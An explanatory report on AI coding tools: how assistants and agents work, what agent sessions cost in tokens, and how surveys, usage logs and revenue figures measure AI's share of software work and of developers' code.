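# AI in software development: how much it is used, and what that implies for capability, jobs and AI progress

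## How AI coding tools work

AI coding tools use a large language model to write, change, explain or check software. The model has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some tools are assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. Others are agents, which take an instruction and then read files, edit code, and run commands and tests over many steps. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, made assistants popular. Since 2025 attention has moved to agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor.

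Writing software is one of the largest uses of AI, and people draw big conclusions from this about programmers' jobs and about AI helping to build better AI. Most of those conclusions depend on which parts of programmers' work the tools take over, since writing code is only one part and often takes up little of their time.

### One small change, from complaint to release

*Agentic AI Engineering in Practice* (Paul, 2026) lists the stages of software development as planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. Each stage can take months for a new product. A small repair goes through shorter versions of the same stages, sometimes in an afternoon.

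Suppose a hotel complains that a booking site billed a guest for one night when the guest had stayed two. A developer looks up the booking and sees that the stay ran from a Saturday to a Monday at the end of March, over the night when European clocks go forward. To count nights, the site takes the number of hours from midnight on the first date to midnight on the last, divides by 24 and drops the remainder. Those two days lasted only 47 hours, so the site counted one night. Understanding the problem might take the developer an hour and produces no code.

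The developer then has to choose a repair. Rounding to the nearest whole number would resolve the complaint with a one-word edit. Counting calendar dates and ignoring hours would be more reliable, but it means changing more of the program, and other parts (the invoices, the cleaning rota) may rely on the old calculation. Either repair takes a few minutes to write. The developer also adds a test, a small program that runs a piece of the software and compares the answer with the right one. Here the test would enter the March weekend and fail unless the answer was 2. The developer then runs all the project's tests, in case the repair has broken something elsewhere.

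So far the change exists only on a branch, a separate line of the project. To get it into the main program, the developer opens a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes for others to check. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the process on that site, which hosts the code of a great many projects: colleagues comment line by line, automated checks run against the change, and a project can block the merge until the required reviews and checks are complete. The colleagues' part, called code review, catches things that tests miss. For example, a reviewer might ask about October, when the same two nights last 49 hours, a case the old code handles correctly by luck. After the merge, the team deploys the new version by copying it to the machines that serve customers, then watches for problems. The process starts again when another complaint arrives.

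Typing the fix was the quickest step, so a tool that did only that, even instantly, would have saved the developer a few minutes.

### Completion, chat and agents

Editors were finishing programmers' words for them long before AI. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, trace the habit to IntelliSense, a 1996 Microsoft feature that looked up which names could fit at a given point in the code. Copilot went much further. GitHub (2021) launched it as a preview that drew on the code already in the file and suggested whole lines or entire functions, a function being a named piece of program that does one job. The model behind it, OpenAI's original Codex, was a version of GPT-3 with extra training on 159 gigabytes of Python code. On 164 short programming problems its first answer was right 28.8% of the time, according to Michels and colleagues. (OpenAI later gave the name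 Codex to its agent, which is a different product.)

Line completion suggests code at the cursor as the user types. In GitHub's tutorial, the user types the first line of a function that counts the days between two dates, Copilot shows the rest in grey, and the Tab key accepts it. The user can also accept part of a suggestion, dismiss it or keep typing. In the hotel story, this would speed up writing the tests and the repair, but the developer would still have to find the right file and know what to look for there. A suggestion could also miscount the days by dividing the hours by 24 and dropping the remainder, and still look sensible.

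In a chat window, a developer can paste in a faulty function, ask why it returns 1 for a weekend in March, and then ask which repair would be safer. But a model without tools returns only text, as Anthropic points out in *How Claude Code works*, so the developer has to copy the code out, run it, and paste any error message back in. From 2023, Cursor reduced this copying and pasting with an editor in which the model could read the project and write changes into it, while the developer reviewed and tested each one.

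AI coding agents can work on a project directly. Cursor describes its agent as a model, a set of instructions and a set of tools for searching the project, editing files and running commands. The agent can therefore handle every step from finding the cause of a bug to opening the pull request, and the developer's work is increasingly limited to stating the problem and judging the result.

*How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,227 AI-related entries from the public list of faults and requests for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Completion was the main topic in 2021 and 2022, chat came in during 2023 and 2024, and agents have been the main topic since 2025. These entries follow whatever Microsoft has just added to the editor, so they are better evidence of when features arrived than of when developers' habits changed. Truell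 (2026), who runs Cursor, gives usage figures in *The third era of AI software development*. In March 2025, Cursor's completion feature had about 2.5 times as many users as its agent, but by February 2026 the agent had twice as many users as completion. Cursor's customers are probably quicker to change than most. According to *Visual Studio Code perde terreno* (ilSoftware.it), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, admitted in an interview that the company had been surprised by how quickly Claude Code changed some developers' habits.

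### Inside an agent session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account from OpenAI, describes how its coding agent works. An ordinary program, called the harness, sits between the model and the computer, so the model never accesses files directly. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, the name of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns text. If that text is a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request.

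Given the hotel's complaint, an agent might first search the project for the word "nights", open the most likely file and read the calculation. It writes a test for the March weekend and runs it. The test fails with "expected 2, got 1", which confirms the bug. The agent changes the calculation to round to the nearest whole number and runs all the tests. The new one passes, but an old one in the invoice code now fails. The agent opens the invoice file and finds that invoices use the actual hour of departure, so rounding bills a guest who leaves at three in the afternoon for an extra night. It changes the fix to count calendar dates instead and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then opens a pull request and writes a short summary for the developer.

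Recorded sessions follow much the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real fault reports from public projects. They published a round-by-round account of one session, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The agent planned in round 1, and by round 10 it was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the fault. It ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, deleted its temporary files in round 28, and wrote its summary in round 31. Over all 500 problems, 34% of Sonnet 4.5's rounds went into the repair, including debugging, and 30% into searching and reading. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and the agent worked alone on faults that had already been written up, so a session with a person steering could look quite different.

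How closely a person supervises a coding tool depends partly on its settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before each file edit and command. In automatic mode, which is the default in the terminal, a second program screens most actions and blocks risky ones. The harness also saves a copy of each file before an edit, so the user can undo unwanted edits, but it can't undo changes to a live database this way.

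With cloud agents, the developer is less involved while the work is being done. In Microsoft's description of Copilot's cloud agent, the developer assigns it a task from the project's list, the agent works in its own temporary environment and opens a pull request, and the developer comments on that until it is right. Cursor's cloud agents work for hours and return logs and video recordings of the running program. Clear instructions matter more here, because there may be nobody available to answer an agent's question, and a wrong guess then surfaces only at review. Cursor's and Anthropic's agents both have a tool for asking questions, so Inside IT's *Dirigenten gesucht*, an article told from Amazon's side, goes too far in claiming that an agent never asks and simply settles whatever the instruction left open.

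AI tools now do some of the code review too. The same article describes Kiro Crew, an Amazon project in which one agent sorts incoming fault reports, another writes the repair, and several AI reviewers running on different models check it. Simple changes then merge automatically, and a person decides on the rest. Three full-time developers merged 1,000 pull requests in a week this way, or about 67 each per day over a five-day week, which is more than anyone reads carefully.

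Some people don't read the code that AI tools write for them. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing what one wants and forgetting that the code exists. Michels and colleagues use the term only for people who check the code by running it, without reading it. By that definition, a developer who has an agent write every line but then reviews and understands all of it is not vibe coding.

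### Tokens

Companies count and bill AI use in tokens, units of text that are roughly a short word or part of one. Software splits the prompt into tokens and gives each a number. The model takes in those numbers (input tokens) and produces new ones (output tokens), which the software turns back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, which may leave out early instructions.

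Agents use many tokens because the harness resends the whole history in every round. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each round adds *d* more, the model has processed *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens after *n* rounds. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per round, 30 rounds take 1.17 million input tokens, although the last prompt holds only 68,000. At $5 per million, the mid-2026 price that Michels and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.8, that input would cost $5.85 without caching, compared with 34 cents for the last prompt alone. Providers reduce this cost by caching the work done on the unchanged start of the prompt and charging much less to reread it. In the Sonnet 4.5 sessions that Bai and colleagues costed, these cached reads were still the largest expense in every phase.

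In one study, coding agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. When one model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. The most expensive attempts succeeded no more often than mid-priced ones, and they repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Human experts' estimates of a task's difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens the agents used.

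Token totals are therefore a poor measure of how much software work AI has done. A developer who moves from chat to an agent may use a thousand times as many tokens without getting nearly a thousand times as much work done. In an extreme case cited by Michels and colleagues, three developers kept about a hundred Codex agents checking every proposed change and bug report on their project, at a cost of $1.3 million in thirty days.

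### Automation and augmentation

Automation means AI does a task in a person's place, and augmentation means AI and a person work on it together. Real conversations can be hard to sort into these categories. Anthropic (2025) used a Claude-based tool to label 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025. The tool classed 79% of conversations in Claude Code as automation, against 49% in Claude.ai, Anthropic's ordinary chat product.

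The 79% of Claude Code conversations that Anthropic counts as automation includes two kinds of use. In 43.8% of conversations, the user handed over the whole task with minimal interaction. Another 35.8% were "feedback loops", in which Claude did the task but the user helped along the way, sometimes only by pasting in error messages. Anthropic acknowledges that feedback loops still require human supervision. If only full handovers count as delegation, fewer than half of the conversations qualify, even though Claude Code was built for delegation. The sample also excluded business plans, and agents have improved a great deal since. A later edition of Anthropic's index, covering all kinds of task, classed just over half of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, while automated use dominated among programs that call the model directly.

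These labels describe how a person and a tool divided the work in a conversation. They don't show whether the code was good, whether anyone used it, or whether the work went faster. Anthropic lists all three among the limits of its study.

### Four inferences from heavy use

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. People infer from such heavy use that developers have become more productive, that AI must be very capable, that programming jobs will disappear, and that AI will speed up its own progress. Anthropic suggested in its 2025 study that jobs centered on simple apps might face disruption first and that better AI coding could speed up AI research.

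None of this follows from use alone. Developers can spend hours with an agent and finish no sooner. Michels and colleagues cite both field experiments in which developers using AI completed 26% more tasks a week and a randomised trial in which AI slowed developers down by 19%. Software may suit AI unusually well, because a failing test immediately shows an agent that something is wrong. If AI makes code cheaper, employers may order more of it. AI research takes computing power and good ideas as well as programming. The report examines the evidence for each inference below, in that order.

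## How much of all AI use is software work

Published estimates of software work's share of AI use range from about 4% to more than half, mainly because companies count different things. About 4% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 were about programming. Software and related technical tasks make up around a third of conversations on Claude. Software work probably accounts for about half of the text that OpenAI's models generate for business customers. Each figure covers one company's products, and several leave out the tools that programmers use most.

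### Sorting conversations without reading them

AI companies prefer not to have staff read customers' conversations, so they use a model to do it. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's method. A model identifies the task the user wanted done in each of a sample of conversations. Software then groups similar tasks under broader headings, and researchers study the groups. If a developer pasted the booking site's night-counting function into a chat, the conversation might be labelled "fix a date calculation" and grouped under debugging. When Anthropic used this method in 2024, coding made up 15 to 25% of conversations, both on Claude.ai and in two public collections of chatbot logs.

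Anthropic publishes a recurring Economic Index on how people use Claude. It matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Anthropic (2026) also has Claude answer questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work and whether it succeeded. OpenAI (2026) uses automated labels too. It first removes identifying details, then publishes figures only for large enough groups, with a little random noise added, so that nobody can identify an individual.

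A conversation can cover several tasks, such as planning a shop and building its website, but a single label records only one. Labels also describe the task rather than the person, so a florist who asks for a web page counts towards software. The O*NET category closest to programming, "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, also includes statisticians and IT support staff. Some labels do well when tested. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) checked labels that sort users of OpenAI's Codex into developers and others, and over 90% of engineers were labelled developers. But they used a small sample of employees with known job titles, who are probably easier to classify than most users.

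A bigger problem is that the samples leave out some users, including programmers whose employers pay for their accounts. *Clio* excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers. OpenAI's public figures on ChatGPT cover only individual accounts and exclude anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training.

### Why coding's share of Claude chats fell

For its February 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and from its API, which other software uses to call the model directly. Computer and Mathematical tasks made up 35% of the Claude.ai conversations, more than any other group. For the June edition, Anthropic sorted conversations by what Claude had produced, and code and technical work made up about a sixth. The June figure covers ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but not Claude Code, which Anthropic examined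 separately in about 400,000 sessions.

Most of the apparent halving of coding's share in four months comes from the change of measure. If a developer asks Claude why a function returns a certain value, the February method would count the conversation as a software task, but the June method probably wouldn't, because the output is an explanation. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations. In the June edition, Computer and Mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use. On something like the old measure, then, the share fell by about five points, though that 30% may include Claude Code.

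Some of the decline in chat is real. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of Computer and Mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, where Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic. Anthropic interprets this as coding moving from Claude.ai to the API. Personal use also grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, as new users arrived with other interests and more people asked about sports results, products to buy and home repairs.

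Coding's share of chats can fall without anyone doing less coding. Suppose 350 out of 1,000 chats are about code. Then 100 of those move to Claude Code, and 500 new users each start a chat to ask for a recipe. Now 250 of 1,400 chats are about code, so coding's share has dropped from 35% to 18%.

The rise in coding's share of API traffic is also hard to interpret, because Claude Code breaks a job into many small calls to the model and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. The repair to the booking site could count once as searching, once as editing and once as testing. So 1% of API traffic may be far less work than 1% of chats, and averaging the two shares wouldn't give coding's share of overall Claude use.

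### ChatGPT

Programming makes up a much smaller share of ChatGPT use. In 2025, OpenAI researchers and outside academics used automated labels to classify 1.5 million queries from Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Programming was 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 100 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. Practical guidance accounted for about 29% of messages, and information-seeking and writing for about 24% each. Writing was the most common use among work-related messages, at 40%.

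*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, quotes a newer global breakdown from OpenAI in which "technical help" makes up 8.5% of messages. That category includes calculation and data analysis as well as programming, so the figure doesn't show that programming's share has doubled. For comparison, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts messages about images and other media at 7.8%.

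Part of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude comes from who uses them. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, while Anthropic trained its early models with coding in mind and attracted businesses that wanted it. Programmers also tend to start using chatbots before other people do. In the four-country study, writing and technical help dominated early ChatGPT use, but practical guidance and information-seeking had overtaken them by 2025. In its September 2025 index, Anthropic found a similar pattern across countries, with more coding where fewer people had adopted Claude and more varied uses where many had. If that is the usual order, coding's share of messages should fall as a chatbot spreads, even if programmers use it heavily.

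The rest of the gap comes from what OpenAI leaves out. Its public data on individual accounts now run to September 2026, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they exclude company accounts and Codex and so probably underrepresent technical use. Leaving out Codex matters more, because the most common uses of company accounts are much like those of individual accounts. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organizations, each sampled six months after it signed up, and found that the most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together. Companies do plenty of technical work with AI, but a good deal of it now happens in agents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is "likely shifting technical work toward coding agents"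 and out of the consumer figures.

### Counting tokens instead of conversations

Coding's share of AI use can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in conversations or tokens. Counting conversations gives a request for a synonym the same weight as an afternoon of debugging, while counting tokens gives more weight to whatever takes more computing. If 20 of 100 conversations are about code, and each uses ten times as many tokens as each of the others, the coding conversations use 200 units and the other 80 use 80 units, so coding is 20% of conversations and 71% of tokens. In general, if coding is a fraction *p* of conversations and each uses *k* times the tokens of the others, its share of tokens is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

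The share of tokens depends heavily on *k*, which varies a lot with the tool. In Anthropic's June data on work-related chats, a conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. If *k* is 3, the 20% of conversations would use 43% of tokens. With agents, *k* can be far larger. Bai and colleagues put an agent's token use at 1,200 times that of a chat about code. At that ratio, a single agent session among 100 conversations would use 92% of all the tokens.

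The most widely quoted figure for programming's share of AI tokens comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year.

That is good evidence that programming took up a large and growing part of OpenRouter's traffic, but the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical AI users. Many are developers, and more than half of the tokens going to open-weight models (those anyone can download) were for role-play, such as interactive fiction. Software categorizes about 0.25% of prompts and responses, and it sees at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. A coding agent's prompt usually opens with standing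 instructions, so the label may describe the agent and not the job it is doing. The 11% starting figure is the least reliable, because OpenRouter only began consistent labelling in about May 2025.

OpenRouter's count includes both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. By late 2025 the average request had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so well over 90% of the total was input. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, partly because agents resend their history every round. Counting all tokens therefore gives programming a much larger share, even when the model writes only a few lines of code.

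OpenAI's figures avoid this by counting only output, and agents' share of output is still far larger than their share of users. Johnston and colleagues looked at the four weeks to June 11, 2026. On individual accounts, fewer than 1% of active users had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined. On business accounts, 17.3% had used it, and it produced 63.3%. These figures imply that the average Codex user generated at least eight times as many output tokens as the average ChatGPT-only user on business accounts, and about twenty times as many or more on individual accounts.

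This concentration doesn't show up in averages. For the average engineer at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced only 26.8% of output tokens, because many engineers didn't use it at all and each counts as a zero. When Johnston and colleagues pooled all the engineers' tokens, Codex's share was 88.3%. The average is the better guide to how far agents have spread among engineers, while the pooled share shows where the computing goes.

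People also use Codex for other work, though. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which put Codex at 64% of enterprise output tokens in June 2026, coding plus "system or agent operations" made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Multiplying the two gives 48%, so software work probably accounts for about half of what OpenAI's models generate for businesses. This estimate is rough because it mixes a share of tokens with a share of messages, ignores any code written in ChatGPT, and counts all system operations as software work, when even recruiters devoted 32% of their agent messages to them. The split between Codex and ChatGPT is also changing fast. ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of tokens in the enterprise data that Chatterji and colleagues studied, which end in March 2026.

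Token shares are useful for estimating how much computing power software work uses, and so how many chips it needs, but like token totals, they are a poor guide to how much the work is worth.

### Revenue

Revenue should be a better guide to value, since customers must think the work is worth the price. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so its coding revenue should track its coding tokens fairly closely. The match isn't exact, because cached text is cheaper and subscribers pay a flat monthly fee.

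The investment firm InterCapital puts Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts the whole company's at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Claude Code therefore brought in about 11% of Anthropic's revenue around the end of 2025. Coding's total share was certainly higher, because companies such as Cursor also pay Anthropic for models to run their own coding tools. Claude Code's share in February was somewhere between 28%, if its revenue is divided by the earlier company total, and 5%, if it is divided by the later one.

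Other evidence suggests that customers who code spend more each than those who don't. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's October 2026 filing that Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers an average of under $75 a month. A developer running one 30-round agent session each working day, at the uncached price of $5.85 a session, would cost more than that in less than three weeks. Calculating coding's share of revenue would also require the number of users of each kind and the average for those who code.

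Aubakirova and colleagues also report that Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period. This is Anthropic's share of the coding market on one service, not the share of AI spending, or of Anthropic's own revenue, that comes from coding.

### Three in ten conversations, one job in 25

Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use, but those occupations make up only 4% of US employment. This is good evidence that AI use, at least on Claude, hasn't spread evenly through the economy. Forecasts that treat programmers' experience as typical of all workers are based on a very unusual group.

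The comparison doesn't show how much of programmers' work AI does. If every programmer asked Claude one small question a day and hardly anyone else used it, software's share of Claude use would be close to 100%, but programming would hardly have changed. The two percentages also cover different populations, since Claude has users worldwide and the 4% counts only American jobs. Claude isn't typical of AI either, and software work would stand out much less on ChatGPT, where programming makes up a far smaller share of use.

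The fact that software work is 30% of use does not mean that 30% of users are programmers. The two shares did match in Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, where about 30% of respondents were in Computer and Mathematical occupations. But managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks were only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic concludes that managers mostly use Claude for things other than managing, and some of that is probably building software.

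## How many developers use AI and how much of their code it writes

Surveys can measure how many programmers don't use AI, but usage logs can't, because they only record people who use the product. In mid-2026, about 83% of respondents to one large survey and 96% of the employed developers in another used some AI tool at work. Developers in the second survey estimated that agents wrote a little under half of their code. The share of public code that can be identified as written by agents is lower, partly because much of what they write isn't marked as such.

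### How many developers use AI

JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells AI coding tools, has some of the highest figures. Its *AI Coding Agents* is based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. At work, 90% used agents at least once a week and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most popular, used by 39% of developers, up from 18% in January. Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same period. JetBrains counts data scientists and testers who write code as professional developers, but about 90% of the sample are ordinary software developers.

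JetBrains set a quota of responses for each region in proportion to its estimated number of developers, then weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. When weighting by region, if a country has 4% of the world's developers but only 2% of respondents, each answer from there counts double. Weighting by familiarity matters because JetBrains recruits partly through its own channels. According to JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), which describes the method for the previous edition, the company takes responses from adverts and referrals as its baseline, then cuts the share of JetBrains users by another 10% because they may be keener to take part.

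This weighting doesn't correct for interest in AI. If developers who like AI tools are more likely to fill in a long survey about developer tools, 90% is too high. JetBrains guarded against this in a separate survey in January 2026 by not mentioning AI in the adverts, so as not to attract enthusiasts or sceptics (*Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?*). Even so, 90% of developers said they regularly used at least one AI tool for coding at work. That figure included ordinary chatbots, and only 74% used a tool made for developers, such as an assistant or an agent.

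Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports lower figures. Stack Overflow (2025) found in a survey that 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, but only 15% used agents daily. In a smaller survey in April 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 37% of all respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% a year earlier. Among developers, the share was 40%.

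The site's 2026 annual survey ran from June 23 to August 5, overlapping with JetBrains' survey. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question used coding assistants or agents. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% used no AI tools, so about 83% used some. The JetBrains figure of 96% comes from IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's full survey.

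The gap is wider for agents. JetBrains reports 90% using them every week, while Stack Overflow reports 66% using agents or assistants at any frequency. Part of the gap probably comes from who answers the surveys. Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and developers who now take their questions to an AI are likely to visit the site less. Some people who took the 2026 survey don't mainly write code, so Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) filters for those who do. About 13,400 of the 30,903 participants didn't answer the question on AI tools. JetBrains' threshold is also low, since a developer who has an agent make one small edit a week counts as a weekly user.

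Smaller samples can give very different results. Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, found that 80.8% of about 550 respondents used agents daily. Two-thirds of the respondents were in the US, and 14% were vice-presidents or directors of IT. Figures for daily agent use in the spring and summer of 2026 range from 37% to 81%. JetBrains' 68% comes from the largest and most carefully weighted of these samples, but the true figure for all professional developers could well be lower.

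The share of developers who use AI at all seems to be close to its ceiling. Among all respondents to Stack Overflow's survey, it rose from 78.5% in 2025 to about 83% in 2026. Some of that rise may come from a change of wording, since Stack Overflow asked about "your development process" in 2025 and "your role at work" in 2026. The time developers spend with AI has more room to grow. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that 31% of daily users spent at least four hours a day with the tools.

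Developers' trust in AI tools fell while their use of them was rising. In 2025, 46% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier according to Tech Brew (2025), and 33% trusted it. The share with a favorable view of the tools dropped from over 70% to 60%. Stack Overflow asked about trust differently in 2026, so it is hard to tell whether trust has recovered. Nearly half of respondents that year said they trusted AI when they could easily check its work, and 6.6% were willing to trust it with important decisions.

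Developers can use an AI tool all day without trusting it, as long as they check its output. Their most common complaint in 2025, from 66% of respondents, was about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Developers have to fix those solutions, and afterwards it is no longer obvious whether the developer or the AI wrote the code.

### One pull request, many answers

The share of code written by AI depends on what one counts and on how one treats human edits. The booking-site repair can show by how much. Suppose the developer ends up with a pull request of 100 new lines, saved in four commits (a commit is a saved batch of changes):

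1. An agent writes 60 lines, and the commit carries a note listing the agent as co-author.
2. The developer rewrites 10 of those lines by hand.
3. The developer types a 20-line test without any help.
4. The developer writes another 20 lines with a completion tool, typing half of the characters and accepting the other half as suggestions.

If every line has 40 characters, the common measures give these results:

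| Measure | What counts as AI's work | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted | Accepted completions, out of those plus all typed characters | 20% |
| All characters | Accepted completions and everything the agent wrote | 64% |
| Lines, strict | Final lines that the agent wrote and nobody changed | 50% |
| Lines, loose | Final lines that the agent drafted or the completion tool helped with | 80% |
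| Commits | Commits with the agent's note | 25% |
| Pull requests, strict | Pull requests that an agent opened | 0% |
| Pull requests, loose | Pull requests containing any agent work | 100% |
| Self-report | Whatever the developer remembers | Perhaps 50–80% |

Counting accepted characters made sense when completion was the main use of AI, but it misses code written by agents unless someone adds their output. The share of code it measures is also easy to confuse with the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that developers accept. A tool that rarely suggests anything can have a high acceptance rate and write very little code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result from Meta, where developers accepted 22% of a completion tool's suggestions and the tool generated 8% of the company's code.

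Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents, but Libnanews points out that this doesn't mean agents write 70% of its code, because pull requests vary widely in size. If agents opened seven pull requests of one line each and people opened three of 100 lines each, agents would have opened 70% of the pull requests and written about 2% of the lines. The shares that AI companies announce for their own code depend just as heavily on the choice of measure.

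None of the measures in the table captures effort, such as the hour the developer spent working out that the clocks had changed.

### What developers report

In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, JetBrains reports that developers said agents had fully generated an average of about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. They said they had written about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% without AI. These averages add up to 112%.

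Some of the excess comes from the answer options. For each kind of code, developers chose a range, such as 1–20% or 81–99%, and JetBrains calculated averages from the midpoints. Someone whose code was 90% agent-written, 5% assisted and 5% manual would choose 81–99%, 1–20% and 1–20%. The midpoints of those ranges are 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111%.

The ranges can't fully explain why the totals exceed 100%. If a developer's three answers are consistent with a true total of 100%, the midpoints of the ranges add up to at most 111.5%, and for many combinations to about 100% or 91.5%. But the group JetBrains calls "AI-assisted coders", 47% of the sample, averages about 40% agent-written, 60% assisted and 20% manual code, or 120% in total. Some developers must therefore have given answers that overlap. The overlap is most likely code that an agent wrote and the developer then edited,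 which could count as either agent-written or assisted. JetBrains excluded responses only if the lowest values in the chosen ranges added up to more than 150% or the highest to less than 80%, which left more room for totals that were too high than for totals that were too low.

Scaling the averages down from a total of 112% to 100% gives about 42% agent-written, 34% assisted and 24% manual code, assuming that developers overstated each kind by the same proportion. If they overstated only the agents' share, agents wrote 35%, and if they didn't overstate it at all, agents wrote 47%. The manual share is probably nearer 27% than 24%, because code written without AI is harder to count twice.

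These are averages over developers, so each developer counts equally, however much code they produce. Suppose agents write 90% of one developer's 1,000 lines and 10% of another's 100 lines. The average is 50%, but agents wrote 83% of all the lines. If heavy users of agents produce more code than other developers, agents' share of all professional code is higher than 42%.

The survey didn't require developers to check a log before answering, so their answers could also be too high or too low. Developers may exaggerate their AI use when their employer or peers admire heavy use, and understate it where it looks like cutting corners. Researchers have studied underreporting for this reason.

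The share of code written by AI varies widely between developers. Around 22% said that agents wrote over 80% of their code. More than half said they wrote less than 20% of their code by hand, and one in five wrote none by hand. Among those who mainly used Codex, 42% said agents wrote over 80% of their code, compared with 32% for Claude Code and 28% for Cursor.

Senior developers were more likely than juniors to hand nearly all their coding to AI, and about a quarter of them handed over more than 80%. Juniors more often wrote code with AI assistance. In Stack Overflow's 2025 data, developers in their first five years of work were the most likely to use AI daily, at 55.5% compared with 47.3% of those with more than ten years. Both findings can be true because people can use AI every day without delegating to it, and delegation is easier for someone who can describe the task precisely and spot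 a bad result.

Developers who mainly work in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in web services and websites, reported that agents wrote 54–55% of their code. Java and Python developers reported 48–51%. Developers in C and C++, which are common in operating systems and devices, used agents least and wrote 38% of their code by hand. Regions differed even more. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers were above the 80% mark, about twice the 16% in Europe and the UK. Part of that gap could reflect differences in how readily people claim to be heavy users.

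In JetBrains' survey, more than half of the employed developers who use agents said an agent had helped with over 60% of their development tasks in the past month, according to IT之家. That help can mean finding the right file or explaining an error, so this figure doesn't contradict the lower share of code that AI writes.

### Recognising AI-written code by its style

Researchers have also tried to identify AI-written code from the code itself, which avoids relying on developers' memories. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. The abstract presents this as the current share, but the Complexity Science Hub, which led the research, dates it to the end of 2024. Claude Code didn't exist yet, so the figure mostly reflects code completion and chat tools.

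The team's 2025 preprint, also titled *Who is using AI to code?*, explains the method. The researchers collected 4,000 Python functions written by people, many of them from 2018, before AI coding tools. They then made an AI version of each: one model described what the function did, and another wrote a new function from the description alone. They used both sets to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a given function. On functions it hadn't seen in training, it scored a random AI function higher than a random human one about 96% of the time.

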